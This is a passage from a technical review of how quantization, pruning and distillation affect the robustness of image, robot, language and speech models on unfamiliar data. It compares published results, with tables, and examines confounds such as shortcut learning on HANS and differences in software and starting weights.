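The ResNet-50 results are weak evidence about quantization, because the tool must have left most of the network unrounded. The model's file stayed at 90.03 megabytes in the PACS experiments, and the ImageNet version shrank only from 97.79 to 91.02. DeiT-small shrank by a factor of 3.2, from 84.17 to 26.16 megabytes. The next table gives its accuracy on ordinary photographs and its average accuracy on four corruptions at the highest severity. The researchers chose these corruptions, contrast and three types of noise,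 as worst cases.

| Weights | Ordinary photographs | Four corruptions, average |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 bits | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 bits | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 bits | 4.6% | 0.2% |

At 4 bits, the model lost 0.9 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and 4.5 on corrupted ones. At 3 bits, it lost 6.2 and 21.9. A general loss of accuracy doesn't explain this gap, because the fall in probits is also about four times as large on corrupted images (0.13 against 0.03 at 4 bits, and 0.76 against 0.20 at 3 bits). At 2 bits, the model lost more points on ordinary photographs, because it had only 34 points to lose on corrupted ones and lost nearly all of them. An excess-error difference can therefore rise with compression and then turn negative when the network collapses.

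Choosing the worst cases makes the problem look more general than it may be. On PACS, DeiT-small kept its in-domain accuracy of 96.4% at 4 bits, but its accuracy on sketches, when they were the unseen style, fell from 68.6% to 64.6%. This was the largest drop for any combination of model and style. The next three were between 1.2 and 1.4 points, and the rest were at most 1.2 points. A typical loss on a new style was probably about a point.

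Recti-Q also introduces a repair of the same name, which freezes the rounded network and trains a small correction to the final layer, using only familiar images. For DeiT-small, the correction recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost on low-contrast images, but at most 0.4 points on each type of noise. It also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on impulse noise by 7.4 points, although rounding had lowered it by only 0.15 points. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the extra training rather than from undoing the damage. Adding the same correction to the original networks would separate the two effects.

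### Robot policies on perturbed tasks

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) tested four quantized models of this kind in more than 180,000 simulated episodes. They used LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks, and LIBERO-plus, which alters those tasks by changing details such as the camera position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. Each quantized model attempted the same altered tasks as its 16-bit original, in the same software.

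They compared plain rounding with AWQ and GPTQ, which use calibration data, and with ActQuant and QuantVLA, which were designed for robots. The robot methods also round the activations to 8 bits. The table shows changes in success rate in percentage points. π0.5 has two baselines because the methods ran in different software.

| Model (original success on LIBERO / LIBERO-plus) | Quantization of the weights | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus |
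|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (96.5% / 86.6%) | Plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 (97.0% / 82.9%) | ActQuant, 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| | ActQuant, 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| | Plain rounding, 3 bits | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (96.6% / 73.0%) | Plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| | ActQuant, 4 bits | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| | ActQuant, 3 bits | −1.7 | −8.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 (93.0% / 78.2%) | Plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.1 | 0.0 |
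| | QuantVLA, 4 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA (92.7% / 52.5%) | Plain rounding, 4 bits | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |

Whenever quantization measurably reduced performance on LIBERO-plus, it reduced performance less on LIBERO. But three of the four models lost almost nothing on either benchmark when their weights were simply rounded to 4 bits, and 8-bit weights were safe for all four. The extra loss on LIBERO-plus was confined to particular quantization methods, 3-bit weights and UniVLA.

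Some of the extra loss on LIBERO-plus disappears on the probit scale. ActQuant at 4 bits lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 0.14 probits on both LIBERO and LIBERO-plus. At 3 bits, it lowered π0.5's success by 0.28 probits on LIBERO and 0.19 on LIBERO-plus. QuantVLA still lowered GR00T's success more on LIBERO-plus, by 0.14 probits compared with 0.01 on LIBERO. The LIBERO values are rough, because at a success rate of 97% one percentage point is about 0.13 probits. Percentage points matter more to someone operating a robot, since each point lost is one more failed task per hundred.

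QuantVLA hurt GR00T's performance under strong perturbations. At the mildest of the five difficulty levels, the quantized model succeeded slightly more often than the original (88.8% against 87.0%), but at the hardest it succeeded much less often (43.8% against 56.2%). AWQ, in contrast, lowered UniVLA's success rate by seven percentage points at the mildest level and by less than five at the hardest, where the original already failed three tasks in four.

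Bukhari and colleagues suggest that rounding errors which are harmless on easy tasks can change a decision the model is already unsure about. This is the margin mechanism, and it fits the result for UniVLA, the only model whose success rate fell significantly with ordinary 4-bit weights. UniVLA chooses its actions from a fixed list of options, as a classifier does, while the other three models output continuous movements. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single model and the experiments measured success rates rather than margins.

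Average action error was a poor predictor of which models would succeed less often. On π0.5, the actions of the 4-bit ActQuant model differed from the original's by 3.3%, and those of the AWQ model by 3.6%, but only the ActQuant model succeeded less often than the original on LIBERO-plus. ActQuant and QuantVLA also round activations, so Bukhari and colleagues can't tell whether that or another part of the methods caused the loss.

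Calibration did not improve robustness. Neither AWQ nor GPTQ was significantly better than plain rounding on LIBERO-plus for any model, and AWQ was 2.4 points worse on UniVLA. By contrast, when language models were pruned to 60% sparsity, the choice of calibration text made a large difference to their programming scores. LoopQ used calibration data only from the familiar tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more varied sample would help.

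The choice of software affected scores as much as some of the quantizers did. The same 16-bit version of π0.5 scored 3.7 points lower on LIBERO-plus in ActQuant's software than in the software that Bukhari and colleagues built, although its LIBERO scores were about the same in both. Researchers who ran the original model in one program and the quantized model in another could easily mistake this difference for harm from quantization.

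### Vision-language models that became more robust to noise

CLIP and similar models classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantization methods to ten such models. They rounded the weights to 8, 6 or 4 bits and the activations to 8.

At 8 bits, the models generally handled artificial corruptions better, with an average relative gain of 8.9% on small images with added noise, blur, or altered brightness or contrast. The same models did slightly worse on natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that classifiers often get wrong. The results therefore support the claim that quantization hurts unfamiliar inputs more when the images come from a new source, but contradict it for artificial corruptions.

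These figures cover only 8-bit models that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on unshifted data. An engineer would apply a similar filter, so the result is relevant to networks that pass an ordinary test, but it does not cover the many that fail. With the simplest post-training methods, accuracy fell by more than 5% in 62% of tests, while a method that first rotates the activations to spread out extreme values had a failure rate of 5.6%.

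The models also relied more on misleading cues after quantization. Bouguerra and colleagues compared accuracy on photographs of animals in typical and untypical settings, and expressed the gap as a share of the accuracy in typical settings, so a model that scores 80% and 60% has a gap of 25%. Simple post-training rounding increased the gap by 2.6 points with 8-bit weights and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. Combining rotation with learned rounding scales left the gap unchanged at 8 bits and increased it by 4.0 points at 4 bits.

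A uniform loss of accuracy also widens this gap. If the model above lost 7.5 points in both settings, its gap would rise by 2.6 points with no change in its use of cues. The increase at 4 bits is harder to explain this way, since that increase would require a uniform loss of about 27 points.

Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the mix of gains and losses to how rounding affects a network's internal features. They split the features into directions, ordered by how much the features vary along each one. Rounding adds roughly the same amount of error in every direction, so it has the most effect where there is little variation. An error with a variance of 0.01 hardly affects a direction with a variance of 1 but is as large as the signal in a direction with a variance of 0.01. On their account, high-variance directions carry coarse features such as overall shape, and low-variance directions carry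 fine detail. A model that depends less on fine detail should tolerate noise and blur, but it will do poorly on sketches and unusual photographs.

Their measurements support the first part of this account, since the rounding error did overwhelm the weak directions. The link from weak directions to fine visual detail rests mostly on earlier research. The account also doesn't fit the 4-bit DeiT-small, which lost the most accuracy on low-contrast and noisy images. The two experiments differ in bit-width, model, image size and severity of corruption. The results may differ because 8-bit rounding changes so few answers that a mild filtering effect can outweigh the damage, while at 4 bits the damage dominates.

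Spare capacity seems to matter here, as it did for pruning. Models that tolerated random deletion of weights also tolerated rounding, with a correlation of 0.91. A smaller model trained on carefully filtered data withstood rounding better than a larger one trained on noisy web data, so size alone didn't determine tolerance. Bouguerra and colleagues saw both the largest relative gains and the largest relative losses on tasks where the original model scored poorly, as one would expect if small margins let rounding change many answers in either direction.

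### Flat minima and quantization-aware training

The robot and DeiT studies rounded networks after training. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training, and researchers disagree about whether this helps or hurts on new domains. The dispute centers on flat minima.

Training looks for weights at which the loss is low. Near such a point, for a single weight w with its best value at w*, the loss is approximately

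L(w) = L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)²,

where h is the curvature. A minimum is flat if h is small and sharp if h is large. Suppose two solutions have the same training loss, with curvatures of 1 and 100. A rounding error of 0.05 adds 0.00125 to the loss of the flat solution and 0.125 to the loss of the sharp one. Averaged over errors spread evenly across one grid step S, the addition is hS²/24. Training that computes the loss with rounded weights therefore has a reason to prefer flat solutions.

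Flatness might also help on unfamiliar data. If the best value of the weight for a new source lies 0.1 away, the loss on that source rises by 0.005 for the flat solution and 0.5 for the sharp one. This assumes that the new source moves the minimum by the same distance in both cases and does not change the curvature, and neither is certain. Curvature can also differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes the curvature but not the outputs.

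Javed, Le and Salzmann (2024), in *QT-DoG*, use the rounding noise from quantization to keep a network from fitting its training domains too closely, and treat the smaller file as an extra benefit. They report flatter minima and better results on unseen domains. Their method rounds only the weights.

*GAQAT* (2024) and *Quantization Meets OOD* (2025), both by Jiang, Meng and colleagues, found the opposite when rounding both weights and activations. They trained a ResNet-50 on several image styles, then continued training with simulated rounding. The table gives results from the 2025 paper, averaged over two random seeds. "Plain" is LSQ, an established method that learns the rounding scales during training. "Flatness" adds a training goal that rewards flat minima, and "Repaired" is the paper's proposed method.

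| Data and bits | Accuracy on | Original | Plain | Flatness | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 8 bits | Familiar styles | 62.0% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| | New styles | 41.0% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| DomainNet, 4 bits | Familiar styles | 62.0% | 61.0% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| | New styles | 41.0% | 39.1% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| PACS, 4 bits | Familiar styles | 96.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
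| | New styles | 85.3% | 57.4% | 55.7% | 59.4% |
| OfficeHome, 3 bits | Familiar styles | 78.4% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| | New styles | 60.3% | 38.2% | 40.0% | 41.3% |

Networks trained with plain quantization-aware training lost more points on new styles than on familiar ones in every row. On PACS, however, the network also lost 16 points on familiar styles, so it would have failed an ordinary test. In probits, the PACS loss was slightly larger on familiar styles (0.94) than on new ones (0.86), and the OfficeHome losses were almost equal. These networks became much weaker in general. The DomainNet networks would pass an ordinary test, and they lost 1.1 points (0.03 probits) on familiar styles and 1.8 points (0.05 probits) on new ones.

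Rounding may not have caused the DomainNet loss. Accuracy on new styles was 39.1% at both 8 and 4 bits, although the 4-bit grid is 17 times coarser. If rounding errors were the main problem, the 8-bit network should have done clearly better. The original network had trained for 15,000 steps and the quantized networks for another 50,000, so the extra training is a likelier cause. A full-precision network trained for the same 50,000 additional steps would test this. It would also be a fairer baseline for the repaired 8-bit network, which beat the original by 0.3 points on new styles.

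The average also hides gains in some domains. In *GAQAT*'s DomainNet results, plain 4-bit training lowered accuracy on real photographs from 57.8% to 52.7%, but raised it on clip art from 59.4% to 60.5% and on quick drawings from 13.8% to 14.8%.

### Why the flatness goal and quantization interfere

Adding a flatness goal improved accuracy on new styles in every DomainNet test but lowered it on PACS at 3 and 4 bits. Jiang and colleagues traced the problem to the rounding scales, which each receive one gradient from the ordinary loss and another from the flatness goal. In some layers the two gradients point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so the scale stops changing before it reaches a good value.

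Their repair measures "gradient disorder", the fraction of transitions between consecutive steps in which the ordinary gradient changes sign. For example, the signs +, +, −, +, + change in two of four transitions, so the disorder is 0.5. The layers with unusually low disorder were the ones where the two gradients cancel. When a scale's disorder falls below about 0.3, the method updates that scale using only the flatness gradient for the next few hundred steps, then measures disorder again.

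The repair raised accuracy on new PACS styles at 4 bits by 2.0 points over plain quantization-aware training, a small part of the 28 points lost. The 2024 paper reports a higher score for the repaired network, 61.3% against 59.4%, but it selected which version of each network to report using data from the test style. The 2025 paper used only the training styles for this, so its figures better indicate what an engineer could expect on a style with no labelled data.

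### Whether the results conflict

Jiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement with QT-DoG mainly to the starting weights. Javed and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Jiang and colleagues argue that this leaks information about the test styles, and they used MoCo-v2 weights, which were trained without labels. When they switched to the ImageNet weights, their plain 4-bit network's accuracy on PACS art images rose from 51.1% to 76.5%, which they describe as similar to QT-DoG's result.

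The switch shows that the starting weights matter a lot, but not that quantization helps. The full-precision network that began with MoCo-v2 weights scored 84.6% on the same art images, still 8 points higher. Leakage would help the original network as well as its quantized version, so it can't by itself explain why one would beat the other. Measuring the effect of quantization requires an original and a quantized network from each starting point.

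Most of the results are compatible, because the experiments rounded different things and began from different weights. Both groups believe that flat minima help on new domains, but they disagree on whether quantization-aware training produces them. Javed and colleagues found flatter minima when QT-DoG rounded the weights, while Jiang and colleagues plotted the loss around networks with 4-bit weights and activations and found sharper ones. Rounding activations could be the reason, since it disturbs the network even when the weights are exactly right. Adding activation rounding to QT-DoG's set-up would test this.

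## Experiments: distilled and pruned language models on unfamiliar text

A language model can get most familiar questions right by relying on a shortcut, and a test made of similar questions won't expose it. Du and colleagues studied whether compression makes this problem worse. They compared BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 109 million weights, with distilled and pruned versions of it. They trained each version on three tasks, then tested it on ordinary development data and on data built so that the usual shortcuts fail.

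### Word overlap and other shortcuts

In MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The old judge praised the lawyer" implies "The judge praised the lawyer" and contains every word of it. A model can therefore do well on many such pairs by answering "implies" whenever the words overlap.

The word-overlap rule fails on "The judge praised the lawyer" and "The lawyer praised the judge". HANS, a set of 30,000 constructed sentence pairs, contains many such pairs. In half of the set, the first sentence implies the second, so a model that always follows the rule scores 50%.

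In FEVER, the task is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A model can often guess the answer from the claim's wording alone, and the Symmetric test sets remove that advantage. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The PAWS test sets contain pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

The compressed models included DistilBERT and MiniLM, which had been trained to imitate BERT-base on general text before Du and colleagues trained them on the tasks. The controls were two undistilled networks of the same size, one made from the first six layers of BERT and the other a six-layer network trained from scratch on general text. The table shows accuracy averaged over three training runs.

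| Version | Weights (millions) | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric (first set) | QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 84.2% | 59.8% | 86.2% | 58.9% | 90.9% | 48.9% |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3% | 51.2% | 84.5% | 51.9% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| MiniLM | 66 | 83.1% | 51.4% | 84.2% | 53.4% | 89.9% | 46.8% |
| First six layers of BERT | 66 | 80.8% | 51.6% | 84.4% | 52.6% | 90.0% | 46.0% |
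| Six layers from scratch | 66 | 81.6% | 52.2% | 85.8% | 54.7% | 90.0% | 46.4% |
| BERT pruned to 60% sparsity | 44 | 83.4% | 52.8% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 90.2% | 45.9% |

DistilBERT scored 1.9 points lower than BERT-base on MNLI and 8.6 points lower on HANS. The drop on HANS is also larger in probits (0.22 compared with 0.08), so a general loss of skill doesn't explain it. If both models answer correctly whenever the first sentence implies the second, BERT-base was right on about 20% of the HANS pairs where it doesn't, and DistilBERT on about 2%.

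Even light pruning did similar damage. At 20% sparsity, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on MNLI but fell by 4.3 on HANS. Du and colleagues also removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the units that relate the words of a text to one another. In three versions pruned this way, MNLI accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original, while HANS accuracy fell by 4.3 to 6.1 points.

The losses were smaller on question pairs, where DistilBERT dropped 1.0 point on QQP and 0.8 on PAWS-Wiki. But BERT-base scored only 48.9% on PAWS-Wiki and 34.7% on a smaller PAWS set, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no task. Because it already follows the shortcut, compression had little room to lower its scores further.

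### Distillation or small size

The controls lost nearly as much on HANS as the distilled models did. All four networks with 66 million weights scored between 51.2% and 52.2%, too close to 50% for the test to distinguish them. In the Office-31 experiment, a directly trained network also did just as badly on new image sources as the distilled ResNets of the same size.

Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the compression process plays a significant role. They measured each model's out-of-domain gap as a share of its accuracy on familiar text, then divided that share by BERT-base's, so a value above 1 means compression widened the gap. Averaged over the three tasks, this ratio was 1.16 for both distilled models and for BERT's first six layers, and 1.13 for the network trained from scratch.

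That difference is too small to support a strong conclusion, and it comes from two of the three tasks. On HANS, the distilled models scored only 1.0 and 0.8 points below the network trained from scratch, and all three were close to 50%. On the first Symmetric set, which has only 712 examples, the network trained from scratch scored 54.7% and the distilled models scored 51.9% and 53.4%. On both PAWS sets, DistilBERT did better than the network trained from scratch. The distilled models' smaller size is enough to explain most of the harm to them.

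BERT pruned to 40% sparsity has about 65 million weights, similar to the two undistilled networks, so they are controls for it too. It outperformed both, scoring 54.7% on HANS, against 51.6% and 52.2% for the controls, and 84.0% on MNLI, against 80.8% and 81.6%. Its HANS score was still 5.1 points lower than BERT-base's.

### Easy and hard examples

Du and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting on easy examples. They used an earlier division of the MNLI development set into easy examples, which a shortcut solves, and hard ones, which it doesn't. At 40% sparsity, the pruned model scored 91.0% on the easy examples and 74.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. The gap grew to 22.7 points at 85% sparsity. The compressed models also tended to be overconfident on the easy examples.

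The growing gap is weaker evidence of a new preference for shortcuts than the HANS result, because a general loss of skill would also widen the gap. If both accuracies at 40% sparsity fell by 0.45 probits, the gap would grow to about 22.6 points without any such preference. On HANS, accuracy fell by more than a uniform loss would cause.

Their repair gives more direct support to the shortcut explanation. They pruned BERT to five levels of sparsity and recorded how much the loss on each training example varied between levels. Low variation marked an example as easy, which agreed with the earlier division in 82.8% of cases. They then softened the teacher's answers on the easy examples before training the student. If the teacher gives probabilities p_j, the student's target is

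s_j = p_j^d / Σ_k p_k^d,

where d is 1 for the hardest example and falls to a chosen minimum for the easiest. Suppose the teacher's probabilities on an easy pair are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With d = 0.5, the targets become 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, which gives the student less reason to be certain about an answer that a shortcut would produce.

MiniLM's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 57.8% on HANS and from 83.1% to 83.7% on MNLI. Ordinary distillation from the task-trained teacher reached only 53.7% on HANS. The network had the same 66 million weights throughout, so its small size did not limit it to 51.4%. A teacher assistant also improved a small student without changing its architecture, which is further evidence against a pure capacity-gap explanation.

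A pruned BERT with the same repair beat the unpruned BERT-base on both Symmetric sets. However, Du and colleagues did not apply the repair to the unpruned model, which might have improved as much.

In related work on image classifiers, Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, trained students to avoid features that the teacher had relied on early in training and later dropped. This method beat ordinary distillation for 12 of 13 teacher-student pairs.

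### Removing layers for a known new domain

Engineers who know the domain where a model will be used can decide which parts to remove using unlabelled text from that domain. In *Model Compression for Domain Adaptation through Causal Effect Estimation*, Rotman, Feder and Reichart (2021) did this to choose which of BERT-base's 12 layers to remove.

They trained BERT on one domain, removed a set of layers, connected the remaining ones and briefly retrained only the task classifier and the layers next to the gaps. They then estimated the causal effect of the removed layers by comparing the two models' predicted probabilities on the same text, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the original model's probabilities for three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the smaller model's are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect on that input is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

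For each domain pair and number of removed layers, they produced 100 candidate models. They then used a regression to predict each candidate's score on the new domain from several quantities, including its score on the familiar domain and its causal effects in both domains. They fitted the regression on other domain pairs, for which they had some labelled data from both domains.

The experiments tested the method on product reviews, pairs of sentences like those in MNLI, and recognizing names in text. Each task had six domains, which gave 30 pairs of different training and test domains. The table shows the average F1 score on the new domain after removing six layers. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

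| Model | Product reviews | Sentence pairs | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.7 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Six layers, chosen by the regression | 76.7 | 64.9 | 52.6 |
| DistilBERT | 64.2 | 44.3 | 52.3 |
| DistilBERT with further training on unlabelled text from both domains | 73.4 | 62.1 | 52.3 |

A model with half of BERT-base's layers came within 1.3 points of it on average and beat it in almost a quarter of the tests. When trained on musical-instrument reviews, the smaller model beat BERT-base on all five other product types, by up to 4.6 points. That source had only about 6,000 training examples, the fewest of the six. The result fits the argument that compression can help on unfamiliar inputs because a smaller network has less capacity to memorise quirks, although the extra retraining could also have helped.

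The main results cover only new domains, so they don't show whether compression hurt unfamiliar text more than familiar text. DistilBERT's 22-point loss on sentence pairs is especially hard to interpret. Du and colleagues' DistilBERT came within two points of BERT-base on MNLI when the training and test data matched. The 22-point loss may be due to the change of genre, or to a training recipe that suited DistilBERT badly.

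For reviews and names, the score of a candidate choice of layers on the familiar domain contributed most of the regression's predictive power, as a relationship like accuracy on the line would suggest. For sentence pairs, the estimated effect on the new domain contributed the most. Choosing a compressed model by its familiar score alone would therefore have been less reliable for sentence pairs, where shortcuts are common.

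### Students of newer language models

Later experiments find the same weakness in newer students. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, distilled two kinds of model. One student was a small DeBERTa-v3, a model in the style of BERT, and the other was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a text generator whose teacher had three times as many weights. (The main text and the appendix disagree about the size of the DeBERTa teacher.)

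They report that the distance between teacher and student grows on unfamiliar data. But their result tables contain only student scores, so an excess-error difference can't be calculated from them. The tables also include no student trained without a teacher, so they can't show whether distillation did more harm than small size alone.

The same student can handle some shifts much better than others. After ordinary distillation, the DeBERTa student scored 92.7% on the sentiment of film reviews and 91.4% on Yelp reviews. On questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD-v2), its F1 score was 70.6, compared with 39.5 on news articles and 28.2 on real search queries.

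Their remedy starts with an auxiliary language model, which writes up to five rephrasings of each training example without changing the correct answer. For MNLI, some rephrasings deliberately reduce word overlap or change the sentence structure. The method then measures how much the teacher's answers differ between versions. If D is the average difference between pairs of answers, the example gets the weight

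w = exp(−D/τ),

where τ sets how strongly disagreement counts. With τ = 1, an example on which the teacher never wavers has a weight of 1, and one with D = 0.5 has a weight of 0.61. The student therefore imitates the teacher most closely where rewording doesn't affect the teacher's answer.

The next table separates the effect of the rephrasings from the effect of the weights. MNLI and SQuAD-v2 are the familiar sources. The MNLI and HANS rows give accuracy, and the others give F1 scores.

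| Student | Test data | Ordinary distillation | With rephrasings | With rephrasings and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | MNLI | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| | HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| | SQuAD-v2 | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| | News questions | 39.5 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| | Search queries | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen | MNLI | 81.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| | HANS | 51.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| | SQuAD-v2 | 75.5 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
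| | News questions | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| | Search queries | 40.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Nearly all the DeBERTa student's gain came from the rephrasings. The weights added only 1.6 points on average across all 16 tests on unfamiliar data, which is unsurprising because they barely changed the balance of the training set. On MNLI, the average weight was 0.87, and the weighted examples carried as much information as an unweighted set 98.6% as large.

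The weights also don't suppress shortcuts that survive every rephrasing. A teacher that follows such a shortcut gives the same answer each time, so D is zero and the student learns the shortcut at full strength. Kannangara and Dutta's proof that weighting helps assumes that the teacher's reliance on shortcuts averages out across rephrasings.

The students gained on new question sources but lost 19 to 27 points on SQuAD-v2. The DeBERTa student scored higher on news articles than on its familiar source, which reverses the out-of-domain gap but leaves the student much worse at the original task. Kannangara and Dutta suspect that the rephrasings moved the training data away from SQuAD-v2. Rephrasings with a fixed answer may, for example, have taught the students to answer every question, whereas SQuAD-v2 includes questions that have no answer.

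More training data improved accuracy on HANS without lowering it on MNLI. When the number of MNLI training examples grew from 5,000 to 50,000, the DeBERTa student's accuracy with the weighted method rose from 83.3% to 87.4% on MNLI and from 52.0% to 68.2% on HANS. The Qwen student's rose from 81.9% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 53.2% to 66.2% on HANS. Neither student changed size, so a score near 50% on HANS doesn't show that a small model has reached its limit.

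### Reasoning models and reversed problems

A model that has learned to solve a problem in one direction may fail on the reverse. For example, it may correctly calculate how many apples Mary has left if she starts with five and gives away two, but fail to calculate how many she started with if she gave away two and has three left.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing to Refine*, argue that distillation amplifies such failures because it teaches a student to copy fixed solutions. They compared a large teacher, Gemini-1.5-Pro, with smaller distilled models on ordinary tests and on tests expanded with probing questions. But the teacher wrote the probing questions, which probably gave it an advantage on them. The earlier research they cite on reversed statements and memorisation during fine-tuning concerns language models in general, so it doesn't show that students lose more than their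 teachers.

Tan and colleagues' main experiments contain a better comparison. The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B, existing models with about 7 billion weights each. Both were tested before and after distillation, so each undistilled model is a control of exactly the same size. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a reversed version. The students trained only on the ordinary problems and material derived from them.

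| Student | Training | GSM8K | Reversed GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No distillation | 90.9% | 75.1% |
| | Teacher's solutions | 86.2% | 78.5% |
| | Forward and backward reasoning | 88.0% | 82.4% |
| | Probing questions | 91.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | No distillation | 41.1% | 17.4% |
| | Teacher's solutions | 52.2% | 26.1% |
| | Forward and backward reasoning | 57.2% | 30.1% |
| | Probing questions | 65.3% | 34.9% |

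Copying the teacher's solutions lowered Qwen's accuracy on ordinary problems by 4.7 points and raised it on reversed ones by 3.4, which narrowed the gap between them from 15.8 points to 7.8. Gemma's gap widened from 23.7 to 26.2 points, but both of its scores improved by about the same amount in probits (0.28 and 0.30). Gemma therefore became better at mathematics in general, without developing a special weakness on reversed problems.

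Qwen's drop in score on ordinary problems probably came from the imitation itself. The model was already strong, and fine-tuning it on solutions for one or three passes through the data lowered its GSM8K score by about the same amount. Qwen also improved by 1.9 to 3.4 points on the three other unfamiliar data sets.

Tan and colleagues' own method trains the student on questions about the reasoning as well as the answer. For example, the student might have to decide whether a text stating that all passengers survived a crash implies that no children died. A probing question is what would change if the text said "most" instead of "all". The student first trains on the teacher's replies to ten kinds of probe. Then, during reinforcement learning, it works through several probes before the original problem. It earns a reward for a correct final answer and a bonus if a full sequence of probes leads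 to better answers than a partial one.

This raised Qwen's score by 0.6 points on GSM8K and 11.1 points on the reversed version. It outperformed the method that explicitly teaches backward reasoning, so practice in a single reversed direction wasn't the only way to improve. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mainly change the structure and format of problems, and that wider changes of subject still need to be studied.

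Both students had 7 billion weights before and after distillation, so we can't use them to learn what happens when a reasoning model shrinks. Without the teacher's scores on the reversed problems, we also can't tell whether the students' scores drop more than Gemini-1.5-Pro's.

### A speech model trained on broad data

Distillation doesn't always make a model much worse on unfamiliar data. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, cited Du and colleagues' results as a problem to avoid when they compressed Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper has an encoder, which converts sound into internal features, and a decoder, which turns them into text. The student kept Whisper's entire encoder unchanged but only two of its 32 decoder layers, which cut the number of weights from 1,550 million to 756 million.

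Gandhi and colleagues trained the student on about 21,000 hours of speech from nine collections, including audiobooks, telephone calls, meetings and parliamentary debates. It learned from the teacher's transcripts, excluding those that differed from the human transcript by more than 10%. They then tested it on four collections that were not in its training data. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

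| Model | Weights (millions) | Short recordings, new sources | Long recordings, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 (teacher) | 1,550 | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Distil-Whisper | 756 | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Whisper medium.en | 769 | 9.5% | 12.3% |

The student's error on new short recordings was on average only one point above its teacher's. On GigaSpeech, a familiar source that Gandhi and colleagues used as the reference, the student's error was 10.5% and its teacher's was 10.7%. The excess-error difference is therefore about 1.2 points. Results varied between sources, and the student was better than its teacher on one collection of financial meetings but made 50% more errors on narrated Wikipedia articles (6.3% compared with 4.2%).

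Whisper medium.en is close to a same-size control for the student, although it handles only English and OpenAI trained it on far more speech. It did better than the student on short recordings and worse on long ones. Distilling a network of this size therefore worked about as well as training one directly, and the distilled model was much faster.

The student tied with its teacher on long recordings partly because two changes offset each other. Whisper sometimes repeats itself or invents words during silences, and the student did this less, with added words falling from 3.3% to 2.1%. But it got more words wrong, with substitutions rising from 3.9% to 5.3%. The tie also depended on both models processing the audio in separate chunks for speed. With Whisper's slower original procedure, the teacher's error was 10.4%, 1.2 points lower than the student's.

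More training data helped most on unfamiliar recordings, as it did for the DeBERTa student on HANS. In shorter training runs, a student trained on 435 hours of speech had an error rate of 17.1% on familiar sources and 13.8% on new ones, which were easier. With 13,933 hours from the same mixture, the error rates were 12.8% and 7.4%. Because the mixture stayed the same, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

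Gandhi and colleagues also trained students of several sizes for the same short time:

| Encoder / decoder layers | Compression ratio | Error, familiar sources | Error, new sources | Excess-error difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 / 32 (teacher) | – | 12.8% | 5.3% | – |
| 32 / 16 | 1.4 | 11.3% | 5.4% | +1.6 |
| 32 / 8 | 1.7 | 11.6% | 6.0% | +1.9 |
| 32 / 4 | 1.9 | 12.0% | 6.5% | +2.0 |
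| 32 / 2 | 2.0 | 12.6% | 7.4% | +2.3 |
| 16 / 2 | 3.5 | 16.0% | 10.5% | +2.0 |

The largest student had an excess-error difference of 1.6 points because it did better than the teacher on the sources it trained on, while its error on new sources was almost the same as the teacher's. Among the students with a full encoder, the difference grew slowly as the decoder shrank, because error rose by 2.0 points on new sources and 1.3 points on familiar ones.

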